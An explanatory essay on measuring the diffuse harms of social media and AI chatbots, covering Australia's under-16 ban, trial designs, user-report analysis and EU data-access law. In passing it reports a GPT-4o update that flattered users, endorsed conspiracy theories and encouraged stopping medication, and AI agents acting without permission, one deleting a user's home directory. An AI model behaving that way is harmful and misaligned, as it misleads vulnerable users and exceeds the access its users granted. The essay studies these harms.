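By their own count, the platforms removed 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December (eSafety, *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*) and had blocked over 300,000 more by March (Digital Watch, *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*). The study protocol estimates that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, so the platforms removed about four accounts for each of them. Yet only 34.7% of the children who had an account before the law said they had lost one because of it. A child can have many accounts,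 some perhaps long abandoned, so the number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many children stopped using the platforms. The regulator is now investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

### Dividing by a small change

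If hardly anyone stops using a product, their wellbeing can't reveal much about it. To get from the effect of a law to the effect of the product, researchers divide, as Allcott and colleagues did to allow for people who went back to Facebook:

$$\tau = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}}{\bar{U}_{\text{after}} - \bar{U}_{\text{before}}}$$

The estimate divides the change in average distress by the change in the share of children who use the product. In the Facebook trial the change in use was 0.871, so dividing by it barely changed the result. In Australia it is between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on what counts as using social media. If the law reduced average distress by 0.01 SD, an invented figure, the estimate would be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.33 SD.

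| What counts as the change | Size of the change | Implied benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer children with an account | 10.3 points | 0.10 SD |
| Fewer children using a restricted platform | 4.4 points | 0.23 SD |
| Children who lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms | 3 points | 0.33 SD |

The same result could support people who think social media does little harm or those who think it does a lot. The fall in use is also uncertain. If it was really two points, the implied benefit would be 0.50 SD.

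Chance errors grow in the same way. If children's distress scores in the two surveys correlate at 0.6, a sample of 800 measures the average change to within about 0.06 SD. Dividing by 0.103 widens that margin to 0.60 SD, and dividing by 0.044 widens it to 1.4 SD. Finding no change in average distress after three months is therefore compatible with social media being very harmful, harmless or very good for children.

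Dividing by the fall in use also magnifies the effect of every other cause of change. If the fall in use had caused the whole 1.4-point fall in distress, dividing by 0.044 would mean that giving up social media lowers distress by about 32 points, on a scale with a range of 24. So something else, such as the time of year, must have caused most of the fall. A larger sample would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

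Dividing a law's effect on distress by its effect on use requires a further assumption, that the law affects distress only by changing use. Australia's law also changed what children thought their friends were doing and what parents thought they could refuse. If those changes help or hurt by themselves, the calculation would count their effects as effects of stopping among the few children who stopped.

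The partial ban may also have left the peer effect largely untested. One parent told eSafety that their 14-year-old came off Snapchat when the law started and enjoyed being off it, but went back after being left out because friends had stayed or returned. That child experienced quitting alone, which existing trials already measure.

The law could still succeed, and stronger enforcement would make the later surveys more informative. The clearest test may come from children who were too young to have joined. Barnes and colleagues expect the law to do more by delaying the start of use than by removing accounts from teenagers who already have the habit. If so, studying these children would measure the effect of joining, which Felton says is what the dispute is about. But the official evaluation included nobody under 10 and ends after two years, while eSafety expects some outcomes to take five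 to ten years.

Other countries could restore a comparison group. Barnes and colleagues note that the British government announced a similar limit for under-16s in June 2026 and that the French National Assembly has voted for one covering under-15s. If the laws start in different years, researchers could compare countries the way they compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. They would have far fewer countries than colleges, though, and would need to ask the same survey questions in each country before its law begins.

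### School phone bans

Some schools ban phones and others don't, which gives researchers a comparison group that a national law doesn't. A 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 of which restricted phones. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but they didn't use them less overall, and their mental wellbeing was no better.

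The same problem arises here as in Australia. The ban changed when pupils used their phones but hardly changed how much they used them. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence that such a ban won't improve wellbeing by itself, but poor evidence that phones do no harm. The schools had also chosen their own policies, perhaps because of problems they already had.

Randomising avoids that weakness. In 2025, Alp Sungu, Pradeep Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen reported a trial with nearly 17,000 students in Indian higher education, in which staff collected phones at the start of class. Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations on average, and more among weaker students, while wellbeing and overall use of digital devices didn't change significantly. Students may have learned more because nobody around them was scrolling, a spillover the trial could capture. But the trial removed phones only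 during class, so its results may not apply to students who go without them all week.

### Randomising whole year groups

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups at random, so friends cut down together and other groups remain as a comparison. In January 2026, researchers in Bradford and Cambridge, led by Dan Lewer and Amy Orben, announced plans for one called the IRL Trial. It was to involve about 4,000 pupils at ten Bradford schools, aged 12 to 15, an age group that earlier randomised trials had left out. An app would limit some year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight, while other year groups continued as usual. Because the app enforces the limit and records use, the change in use should be much larger than in Australia, although pupils may have other devices.

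Statistical precision is the main cost. Pupils in the same year group share teachers, neighbourhoods and friends, so their answers are somewhat alike, and each extra pupil adds less information than a stranger would. The number of pupils a trial needs grows by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of pupils in each group and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. With 130 pupils in a year group and $\rho$ at an assumed 0.02, the trial needs about 3.6 times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Four thousand pupils then give about as much information as 1,100 independent ones, and a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.17 SD.

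That would be enough to detect the society-wide effect of 0.225 SD in the earlier invented example, if an hour a day did nearly as much good as quitting. It would miss an effect of 0.05 SD, because detecting one that small would take about 45,000 pupils in roughly 350 year groups.

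## User reports, chat logs and incident counts

The Bradford trial can find only harms that its questionnaires cover. Every method described so far has this limit, because researchers choose an outcome before they estimate an effect on it. User reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't spotted the problem before release and withdrew the update by the end of the month.

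Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that this was partly luck, because the fault affected almost everybody and led to funny or alarming posts. They ask how anyone would notice a subtler fault.

### What each source misses

Social media posts over-represent problems that people enjoy sharing. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to have reinforced over weeks. These stories reached national magazines but did not prompt as quick a response, perhaps because each seemed to be one person's misfortune.

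Formal complaints depend less on popularity, but someone still has to notice that something is wrong and blame the product. What the recipient does with them also matters. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, so cases get closed one at a time. Staff at the American database of suspected vaccine side effects instead look for reactions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

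Incident databases mostly record news events. The OECD uses language models to collect incidents from the world's press and has over 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers contribute to, has over 1,600 reports. Dai and colleagues point to an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The entry documents a misuse but doesn't show how often the software fails. Diffuse harms rarely appear in these databases because there is no event for a journalist to report.

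Companies can also analyse users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar chats and has Claude label the groups, so analysts can discover uses they hadn't thought to look for, including among people who never complain. But chat logs contain only what happens inside the product. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely without AI assistants, although few of their logged conversations had been personal. Searching those logs for signs of loneliness would have turned up very little, because the harm, if there was any, came from people talking to each other less.

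### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find a product's unexpected effects in public posts about it. The researchers collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns recurring features of text, to find 128 topics rather than choosing topics beforehand. They removed 42 that were generic, rare or about matters such as image generation, then had a language model label every post.

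Questions about basic use became rarer as ChatGPT became commonplace. Posts about using it for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

That date is uncertain because the researchers let each trend change slope only on the dates of 12 major releases. The method would have assigned a change that began in June to the release before or after it. They make no formal causal claim. The increase itself is better supported. A share can rise because people post less about other things, but that would explain the therapy figure only if the total number of posts had fallen by more than three-quarters, and the researchers found no such match with overall volume.

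More posts about therapy don't necessarily mean more harm, though. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship also described ChatGPT having a positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The study found that this use is growing, but trials and panels are needed to determine whether it hurts people.

To see whether anyone could have noticed in time, the researchers replayed the posts in date order through a monitoring method called PuLSE, which tests whether a topic's share has risen more than 5% above its earlier level. An ordinary significance test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so PuLSE uses tests that keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%, however long they run. PuLSE raised an alarm for therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the April update made ChatGPT's behaviour a public issue.

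This is a real success for the method, but hindsight helped, because the researchers chose by hand which topics to monitor when they already knew what had happened. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, and the Washington Post ran an article on AI therapy four days before the alarm. Topics learned from the first 16 weeks of posts never triggered an alarm, so the result depended on relearning them in April 2024. An alarm for posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have sounded at about the same time as the one for therapy, and it's unclear whether anyone would have thought it important.

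### Sorting 5.7 million posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, cast a wider net. The team, mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a Gemini model at every step:

1. It picked out about 575,000 posts describing harm from AI, or serious distress about it.
2. It recorded who was affected and how severe the author thought the harm was, then summarised each post.
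3. It extracted 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks", and merged them in batches into about 43,000.
4. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without seeing any existing list of AI risks.
5. It assigned every post to one or more of these.

Some of the results don't appear in expert lists. About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The change was visible in the posts within days. Reports of AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, including one in which an agent deleted a user's entire home directory.

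The researchers checked each step by hand. In a sample of 50 posts that the model had flagged as harms and 50 that it hadn't, 35 of the flagged posts were correct and the model had missed one harm post among the unflagged ones. They report that it caught 97% of harm posts. That figure is too high for the full collection, because unflagged posts made up half the sample but about nine-tenths of the collection. If the model missed one in 50 of roughly five million unflagged posts, it missed about 100,000. It correctly flagged about 400,000, so it caught around 80%. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

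In a test of the final categories, 89% of the assigned labels were right. But the two researchers who checked them agreed with each other on only 72% of posts, which suggests that the categories are blurred. These checks establish that the model read the posts much as a person would, but not that the harm happened or that AI caused it.

The team also compared its categories with a list of 24 risks compiled at MIT. The posts fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting. Rowe and colleagues accept that individuals can seldom trace society-wide changes to a particular AI system, so the method is weakest at detecting effects that are hard to see in any one person.

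### The missing denominator

A count of reports depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = N \times q \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $q$ is the share of them who have the problem in a given month, whatever the cause, and $r$ is the share of those people who blame the product and say so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has ten million users, 1% of them start sleeping badly in any month, and one in 1,000 of those complains about the chatbot. That produces 100 reports even if the chatbot is harmless. If the chatbot raises the rate of bad sleep to 1.05%, it harms 5,000 people a month but produces only five more reports, too few to distinguish from chance. If the chatbot is harmless and a newspaper article doubles $r$, the count rises to 200 although nobody is sleeping worse.

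The number of users changes too. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, so reports would have risen by about an eighth even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

The share of people who speak up also varies by type of problem. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of complaints about it on the forum involved emotional attachment or support, whereas OpenAI's researchers estimated that such topics made up under 2% of messages. Dai and colleagues read the gap as a sign of how much this use matters to people. People may also be more likely to post about losing a companion than about getting worse spreadsheet formulas.

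### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Drug regulators have the same problem, since they seldom know how many patients took a drug or how many reactions went unreported. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which needs no count of users. It compares the share of a product's reports that concern one problem with the same share for other products. Here is an invented example:

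| Reports received | Poor sleep | Anything else | Total | Share about sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{30/1{,}000}{100/10{,}000} = 3$$

A common rule of thumb is to investigate a ratio of at least two if it is based on at least three reports and passes a significance test. A larger user base doesn't distort the ratio, because more users mean more reports of every kind.

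Publicity distorts the ratio. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 reports about Chatbot A mention poor sleep. A newspaper then links the chatbot to insomnia, and 60 more users who sleep badly decide to report it. The share becomes 90 out of 1,060, and the ratio rises to 8.5 though nobody's sleep has changed. A surge of reports about another problem has the opposite effect. If a billing error instead brings in 1,000 complaints about Chatbot A, the sleep share falls to 30 out of 2,000, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the warning disappears.

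The ratio also can't detect a harm common to all the products. If every chatbot disturbed sleep equally, the share would be the same in both rows and the ratio would be 1. Comparisons between more and less exposed jobs similarly cancel out any effect AI has on both.

### Testing which groups report too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for cases where the makeup of the user population is known. If a group makes up 10% of users but 17.5% of reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Its members may report problems more readily, but if they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per real case as users in general, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 1.25 has to be assumed, because it can't be estimated from the reports alone.

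Reports arrive one at a time, and the aim is to raise an alarm early. One version of the test works like a series of bets. For a group with 10% of users, it checks whether the group files more than 20% of reports. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with £1. Each report from inside the group multiplies her money by 1.8, and each report from outside multiplies it by 0.8. The test raises an alarm if she reaches £290. If the group files exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair and her chance of ever reaching £290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups under test, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. If the group files half of all reports, she typically reaches £290 after about 31 reports.

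The full method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in. The researchers ran it on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. With the same threshold of twice the expected share, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. But the researchers gave it only the myocarditis reports, and doctors had already noticed the problem in individual patients, so the test established only who was most at risk.

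They also took real American mortgage applications and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. The groups the test flagged first had usually received refusals that seemed unjustified at 1.5 to two times the average rate. In one simulation, where applicants in the worst financial position complained most, the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose average risk was only 1.05 times the norm.

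The test can't detect a harm that falls evenly on all users, because each group then files its expected share of reports.

### What companies have published about distress

Company figures do have a denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of weekly users show signs of serious distress. Platformer converted the estimates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

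| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are useful for deciding how many people need help, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many people come to a chatbot because they are already in distress. About one in eight American adolescents and young adults ask chatbots for mental health advice, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Even if a chatbot helped all of them, its logs would still be full of distress. The logs don't show how users would have fared without ChatGPT, because they contain nothing about people who don't use it.

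Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI warns that even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The measured share would be 0.07%, and nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't state how far its estimates correct for this. A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users showed suicidal intent each week, the yearly share would be 0.15% if they were always the same people, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

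A change in this share over time would be more informative, but OpenAI says later measurements may not be comparable because it keeps revising its definitions. It also reported that a new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that broke its guidelines in these conversations. This figure describes ChatGPT's replies, and users might not feel any better.

OpenAI's next update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave no new percentages. In October 2026 the company published its first report on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), that figure is an average. Fewer than 2% had used it for over three hours without a break. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the same report, adds that teenagers stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared.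 OpenAI cites this as evidence that its measures work, but without a control group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

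## What to record before a technology is released

OpenAI could have tested whether its reminders to take a break work by switching them on for a random half of teenagers and comparing how long each half kept chatting before giving the reminders to everyone. Many of the gaps in the evidence on social media and AI arose because nobody arranged such a comparison, or took a measurement, before the release.

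### How many people a baseline needs

A baseline for a diffuse harm has to be large, because the harm is small. Suppose researchers compare two groups of $n$ people on an outcome measured in standard deviations. The average of each group varies by chance with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect $\delta$ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So

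$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Surveying the same people before the release reduces the number needed, because their earlier scores partly predict their later ones. If the two scores have a correlation of $r$, only $1 - r^2$ of the variance in the later scores remains unexplained, which is 64% when $r$ is 0.6.

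When a whole school gets a product at once, the number of pupils also has to grow by the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$, as in the Bradford trial. The factor comes from the variance of the average across $k$ schools with $m$ pupils each, where a share $\rho$ of the variation lies between schools and $1-\rho$ within them:

$$\frac{\rho}{k} + \frac{1-\rho}{km} = \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{km}$$

For unrelated people it would be $1/km$. With 100 pupils per school and $\rho = 0.02$, the factor is 2.98.

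| Effect to detect | People per group | People per group, with a baseline ($r = 0.6$) | Schools of 100 pupils per group, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 250 | 12 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,020 | 187 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 25,100 | 1,170 |

Surveying more pupils at each school helps only up to a point, because the $\rho/k$ term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. Even with unlimited pupils per school, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 126 schools in each group. A company that releases a product in six regions faces the same limit, even if it surveys a million people in each.

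Current trials of AI are mostly much smaller. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who measure how much AI helps people perform tasks. The median study they discussed had 110 participants, enough to detect an effect of about 0.53 SD. That may be adequate for detecting a large gain in performance, but it is far too few people to reliably detect a small change in loneliness.

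### Collecting the baseline in time

Australia's evaluators had a year's notice, since the age limit became law in December 2024 and took effect in December 2025. But eSafety was still changing questions after the baseline survey had started, and three of the four panels it used stayed open until nine days after the limit began. When a company announces a feature on the day it launches, researchers get no notice, so the baseline has to come from a survey that is already running. That survey needs general questions about sleep, mood, friendships and work, and researchers must be able to add questions about a new product.

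The way researchers recruit people affects how many they need to recruit. eSafety expects to keep 78% of people after two years from a panel recruited by random sampling, but only 8% from commercial panels that anyone can join. To finish with 4,020 people in a group, a study would have to start with about 5,200 people recruited by random sampling or 50,000 from commercial panels.

Linking survey answers to official records helps with drop-out, because hospitals still have records for patients who stop answering surveys. It also avoids relying on what people remember. But in Australia only 9.3% of eligible families completed the forms for linking health records. At that rate, researchers would have to ask about 135,000 people to get two groups of 6,280. A statistics office that already holds everyone's records, like Denmark's, can avoid most of this loss.

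Some harms already have a baseline. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) point out that authorities were already recording losses from online fraud before generative AI, so an increase would be detectable. A baseline for trust is harder to establish. They argue that finding out whether fabricated research papers are eroding trust in science would require two baselines, one for how often journals rejected or retracted unreliable papers before AI, and one for what the public thought of scientific articles. Retraction databases exist, but only editors and reviewers know how many papers they rejected.

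### Drawing lots for who gets it first

Companies often release products in stages because they can't serve everyone at once. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called staged releases an underused opportunity. If a company randomizes the order in which people get access, researchers get an experiment at little extra cost. Drawing lots to decide when each of the 775 colleges got Facebook would have answered Eckles's main objection to the study of its rollout.

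The company should release the product in random order to whole regions, schools or employers, so that people get it along with their friends and colleagues. Within each region that has the product, the company should also keep a small, randomly chosen holdout group that goes without it for much longer. For the invented product with a harmful peer effect, in a region where 90% use it, users are 0.23 SD worse off than people in regions still waiting, and the holdout group is 0.18 SD worse off. The holdout group's 0.18 SD is spillover, and the further 0.05 SD among users is the effect of a person's own use.

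Holdout groups can be small. If a company surveys ten users for every person it holds out, it needs about 3,450 people in the holdout group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. That is 0.003% of the users of a product with 100 million users. Twitter kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed, so holdouts are feasible.

People who have to wait for a feature may miss something good. This is a weak objection to a staged release, because the same number of people wait whoever goes first. It is a real objection to a holdout group, whose members lose more the more beneficial the feature is. For instance, a company shouldn't hold back a feature that detects suicidal users better once there is good evidence that it works. An independent board with the power to end the holdout early, as in medical trials, would limit the loss. But the objection assumes that the feature is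 beneficial, and usually nobody has tested that.

Competition makes regional holdouts harder. Withholding a model from a few thousand people costs a company almost nothing in sales, but a company that kept its best model out of half its regions for a year would lose those customers to rivals. No company is likely to do this voluntarily, and detecting society-wide harms that take years to appear would require a delay at least that long. A regulator could require every company to follow the same random schedule, but it would have to be willing to delay a popular product for voters in some regions. A delay of a few months is more realistic. It would detect fast spillovers but miss slow ones.

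Companies also have a legal reason not to measure harms, because a lawsuit can make the results public. Meta ran a trial in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The results came out through a lawsuit, and Meta's critics now cite them.

### A log of versions

An AI model can change during a study, as Facebook's ranking did around the 2020 election. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that while his team was designing a study, the model they planned to use began refusing more requests. The model's name stayed the same, he said, but the team could no longer get the earlier version.

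A log that would solve this needs one line for each change in what a user gets, with:

- the date and time
- an exact identifier for the model, and others for its standing instructions and safety filters
- which features were on, such as memory, voice or web search
- the country, and the group that the user had been randomly assigned to

The log needn't contain any conversations. Researchers can use it to work out how a change affected their results. If the company updates the model for everybody on day 14 of a 28-day trial, the comparison between groups is still valid, but it estimates the effect of a mixture of two versions. If the update reaches one group first, the groups differ in more than the researchers intended. If the company gives the new version to a random half of users a month early, the log lets researchers compare the two versions directly. Paskov and colleagues also report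 a proposal that companies guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, which is practical for a month but unrealistic for two years.

One objection to panels is that by the time a two-year study reports, the company will have retired the model that its participants started with. Researchers can instead estimate the effect of having access to a product while its maker keeps updating it. This is what users experience, and researchers can measure it directly with a holdout group. They can also recruit a new group of first-time users every six months and ask them the same questions, to see whether the effect of the first few months of use is growing or shrinking from one version to the next.

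The objection still holds for anyone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to keep on sale. If a harm develops over two years and people used eight versions in that time, researchers can't trace it to one of them. A warning may also arrive after the company has changed the design that caused the harm.

### Outcomes chosen beforehand, and outcomes nobody expected

Before a technology is released, researchers should publish the main outcomes they will measure, the groups they will compare and the method they will use, because one survey can support thousands of different analyses. They should also publish the smallest effect they would consider important. Otherwise, one side can dismiss an effect of 0.05 standard deviations as trivial while the other argues that it matters across a billion users.

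The list of main outcomes has to be short. Testing 20 outcomes instead of one raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD from 6,280 to about 11,950 people per group, using the usual (Bonferroni) correction, which divides the significance threshold by 20. One or two main outcomes and a longer list of secondary ones is a reasonable compromise.

The most important harm may be one that nobody thought to measure. Few people in 2004 would have thought to ask whether Facebook made students overestimate how much their classmates drank. Randomly assigning early access partly solves this problem, because researchers don't need to choose the outcomes in advance. If the company keeps a permanent record of who got the product early, researchers can compare the groups' exam results or prescriptions ten years later. User reports can also suggest new questions for later surveys. To avoid being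 misled by chance, researchers can search for unexpected effects in a random half of the participants and test whatever they find in the other half.

Conditions before release can be reconstructed later only for outcomes that leave a record. Nobody can go back to a particular month and ask people how lonely they are or how often they call their parents, so the general survey has to include such questions before release, even when no theory links them to the product.

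### Substitutes, non-users and leaks

People who left Instagram in the 2020 trial spent the time on other apps, and Australian children kept viewing social media without accounts. To know what a study is comparing, researchers have to measure everything that people might use instead, including AI assistants built into search engines and email programs. Phone tracking captures only part of this use, and on iPhones the Australian tracker misses some apps. Asking people is less precise but covers more.

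The study also has to include non-users from the start. A company can only survey its customers, so it misses people such as the friend who gets fewer phone calls once a customer starts using the product. Researchers should draw their sample from the whole population, then record who takes up the product and when.

People also get hold of products that are unavailable in their country, as happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT. This shrinks the difference in use between the groups, so the study needs a larger sample. If the share of users in the two groups differs by $c$, the sample must be $1/c^2$ times as large as it would be if everyone in one group used the product and no one in the other did. Suppose 90% of people use a product where it is available, and 30% use it or something equivalent where it is not. Then $c$ is 0.6, and detecting an effect of 0.05 SD on each user takes about 17,400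 people per group instead of 6,280.

An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study compared AI trials with drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Experts suggested lending participants laptops that block AI sites, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. Excluding them brings back the selection problem that Allcott and colleagues avoided, so it is better to use the admissions to estimate $c$. For an ordinary chatbot released into a market full of similar ones, $c$ would be close to zero and no sample would be large enough. A staggered release can therefore measure the effects of a distinctive feature, or of a whole type of product if every company has to follow the schedule, but not the effects of another similar assistant.

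### Who holds the data

| Record | Who holds it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version each user had, and when | The company | An auditor with access to its systems |
| Who was randomly assigned to wait | The company | Anyone with a copy lodged before release |
| Mood, friendships and use of other products | Survey organisations | Other researchers, by repeating the analysis |
| Hospital visits, exam results, pay | Public agencies | The agencies and researchers they approve |

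The company knows who had the feature, but a health service holds their health records, so someone has to link the two. A statistics office could do this for an AI product, as the owner of the student survey did for the study of Facebook's rollout. The company would send the office a list of who got which features, the health service would send the outcomes, and researchers would see neither names nor conversations.

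Giving the random list to an outside body before release also makes it harder for a company to change the groups afterwards. Only an auditor, though, could confirm that people on the list received what the company says they received.

### What European law lets researchers ask for

Social media companies now voluntarily give researchers less access to data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the following year. The main legal replacement is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision, *Art. 40 DSA*, regulators can require a company to explain how it designs and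 tests its algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data, but only to study "systemic risks" and what companies do about them. Anyone with a non-profit research purpose can ask for data that is already public.

Systemic risks include harm to users' mental wellbeing, so most questions about diffuse harm qualify. Researchers can also request a broad range of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) mentions records of what individual users saw, the results of tests on new features before release, and changelogs for content moderation systems. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds.

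A company can, however, reply that the data doesn't exist, and the regulation accepts this as a possible justification. Article 40 therefore gives researchers a way to see a holdout group or a version log if a company has kept one, but it doesn't require the company to keep one. This gap and the legal risk of finding out that a product does harm give companies a reason to record less.

The procedure is also slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on the day the system opened in October 2025. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven counts. Among other things, it said the team hadn't proved they were university researchers, because the documents were in the wrong language, and hadn't adequately justified the data and time period they requested. Anyone studying a harm that builds up slowly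 and in unknown ways will repeatedly have trouble with that second requirement. Goanta and Iamnitchi now regard an application as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security staff should prepare. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One early request came from AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, which asked Google how many people still visit websites after reading an AI summary.

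Chatbots do not fit neatly into the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, with duties that start by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the Commission chose that category because the DSA has none for large AI services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unsettled whether ordinary chats count. They argue that the chat function could qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, researchers may get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but none on how people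 confide in it. A companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU would not have these duties, even if its users were strongly attached to it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, serious harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a slight increase in loneliness among a million users wouldn't count. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks companies to keep monitoring after release, for instance through user feedback, but neither the code nor the Act requires a comparison group.

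Privacy law limits what can be recorded. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. According to its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a company that identifies systemic risks in its service will probably also have to assess the risks to people's personal data. Privacy objections are strongest against collecting conversations, and most of the plan doesn't need them. It needs a list of who had which feature, and outcomes that people consented to share or that a statistics office already holds. The Commission's regulation also lets regulators require researchers to work inside a secure system from which no data leaves. But linked health records are sensitive even without names, and the Australian figures suggest that most families will refuse. Respecting their refusal unavoidably makes the sample smaller and less representative.

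### What existing programmes record

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs a survey in many countries every two months. The survey tracks how AI spreads, how much people trust it and whether they think it is worth the risk, according to Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*. Its questions include whether employers expect people to use AI and whether respondents know somebody who lost a job to automation. In one round, people ranked chatbots second only to their family doctor for acting in their best interest, ahead of elected representatives and faith leaders.

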